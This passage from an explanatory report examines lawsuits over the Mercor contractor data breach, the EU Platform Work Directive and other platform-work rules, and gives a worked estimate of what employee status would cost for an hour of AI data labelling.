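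Contractors began suing the next day. HR Dive counted at least four cases in federal court in northern California that month. By 23 April there were at least seven class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports that one plaintiff, Lisa Gill, alleges the breach exposed the data of more than 40,000 people. The classes overlap, so the number of suits doesn't show how many people had their data exposed.

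The plaintiffs allege that the stolen material included recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, makes similar claims about a suit filed on 21 April. The breach isn't in dispute, but the plaintiffs still have to show that Mercor failed to take proper care. Mercor can point out that the attack came through another organisation's software, though the plaintiffs can reply that Mercor chose to collect and keep the recordings.

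Some of the allegations against Mercor would matter even without the data breach. Plaintiffs claim that it shared monitoring data with clients, used recorded interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor called the claims speculative and said it complies with all relevant laws. If the allegation about other companies' material were true, an AI developer could have bought training data that Mercor had no right to sell.

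### What the EU's platform rules add

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires every member state to have national rules on platform work by 2 December 2026. Its definition of a platform covers online work as well as deliveries and taxis. A company counts as a platform if it provides a service electronically at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them.

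Outlier appears to meet this definition. A vendor that builds a dataset first and then looks for buyers might argue that no customer requested the work. A developer that hires labellers directly to work on its own model would probably fall outside the definition. The rules apply to work done in the EU wherever the platform is based, so they could protect a labeller in Vienna working for a Californian company, but not one in Nairobi.

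Under the directive, a worker first has to show facts that suggest control and direction, as national law and court decisions define them. The law then presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise. This presumption is weaker than California's, which applies from the start. It also doesn't automatically apply to social security or tax cases, so a labeller who wins employee status in a labour court could still have to argue separately about social insurance.

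Some countries already had their own presumptions of employment. Spain's 2021 law covers only delivery riders, so it doesn't help labellers. Belgium and Portugal have had broader rules for digital platforms in force since 2023.

The directive also gives contractors some protection. A person, not an automated system, must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker can ask for reasons and a review. These rules would have helped the Outlier worker who lost access for three months. The directive also restricts automated face recognition, but this restriction is aimed at searching a database for a matching face, so comparing a worker's face with their own passport may remain legal.

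Countries have also been negotiating worldwide standards on platform work. In June 2025, the International Labour Conference, the annual meeting of the UN's labour agency, agreed to develop a convention, which would bind only the countries that ratify it, and a recommendation, which would serve as guidance. It left the final texts for June 2026. The United States, where most of the large vendors are based, has ratified only 14 of the agency's more than 190 conventions.

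### What employee status would add to an hour of labelling

Take a Californian contractor on $21 an hour, about the median for contractors in the union's survey. Suppose she labels for 29 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, and spends another three hours a week on unpaid waiting and training. As an employee, she would cost the vendor roughly this much:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per hour of labelling |
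|---|---|---|
| Pay for labelling | Same rate as before | $21.00 |
| Waiting and training | 150 hours a year at $16.90 | $1.75 |
| Sick leave | 40 hours a year, all used | $0.58 |
| Social Security and Medicare | 7.65% of wages | $1.78 |
| Unemployment and accident insurance | 2% of wages | $0.47 |
| Internet and equipment | $600 a year | $0.41 |
| Total | | $25.99 |

The extra $4.99 makes a $21 hour about 24 per cent more expensive. At Mercor's gross margin of 33 per cent, a vendor would keep about $10.34 of what it bills for that hour, and the extra cost would use up nearly half of that.

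The result depends heavily on whether the waiting time counts as work. If the labeller is free to do as she likes while she waits, and has no compulsory training, the vendor may owe nothing for those three hours and the total falls to about $24. If those hours do count, she works 32 hours a week, which is above the 30-hour threshold at which large American employers must offer health insurance or risk a penalty. If the vendor contributed $500 a month to her insurance, the total would rise to about $30, or 43 per cent more than her original rate. The vendor would then have a strong reason to cut her hours.

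The example also leaves out overtime. California requires one and a half times the normal wage after eight hours in a day and double after twelve, so a 16-hour day earns 22 hours' pay. At $21 an hour, the overtime premium is $126, within the range of the bonus Outlier reportedly offered for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours.

Paying a specialist on $110 an hour the minimum wage for the same waiting time would add less than 2 per cent to her pay for labelling, compared with about 8 per cent for the generalist. In many EU countries, employers' social contributions are a much larger share of wages than in the United States, so the increase could be larger there.

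The labeller already bears much of the $4.99 through unpaid hours, her own equipment and the employer's half of her Social Security and Medicare contributions. Employee status would move those costs to the vendor, which might try to recover them by lowering her wage. To keep the total at $21, it would have to pay her about $16.57 an hour, which is below California's minimum. It could avoid that limit by hiring in a state with a lower minimum wage, or in another country.
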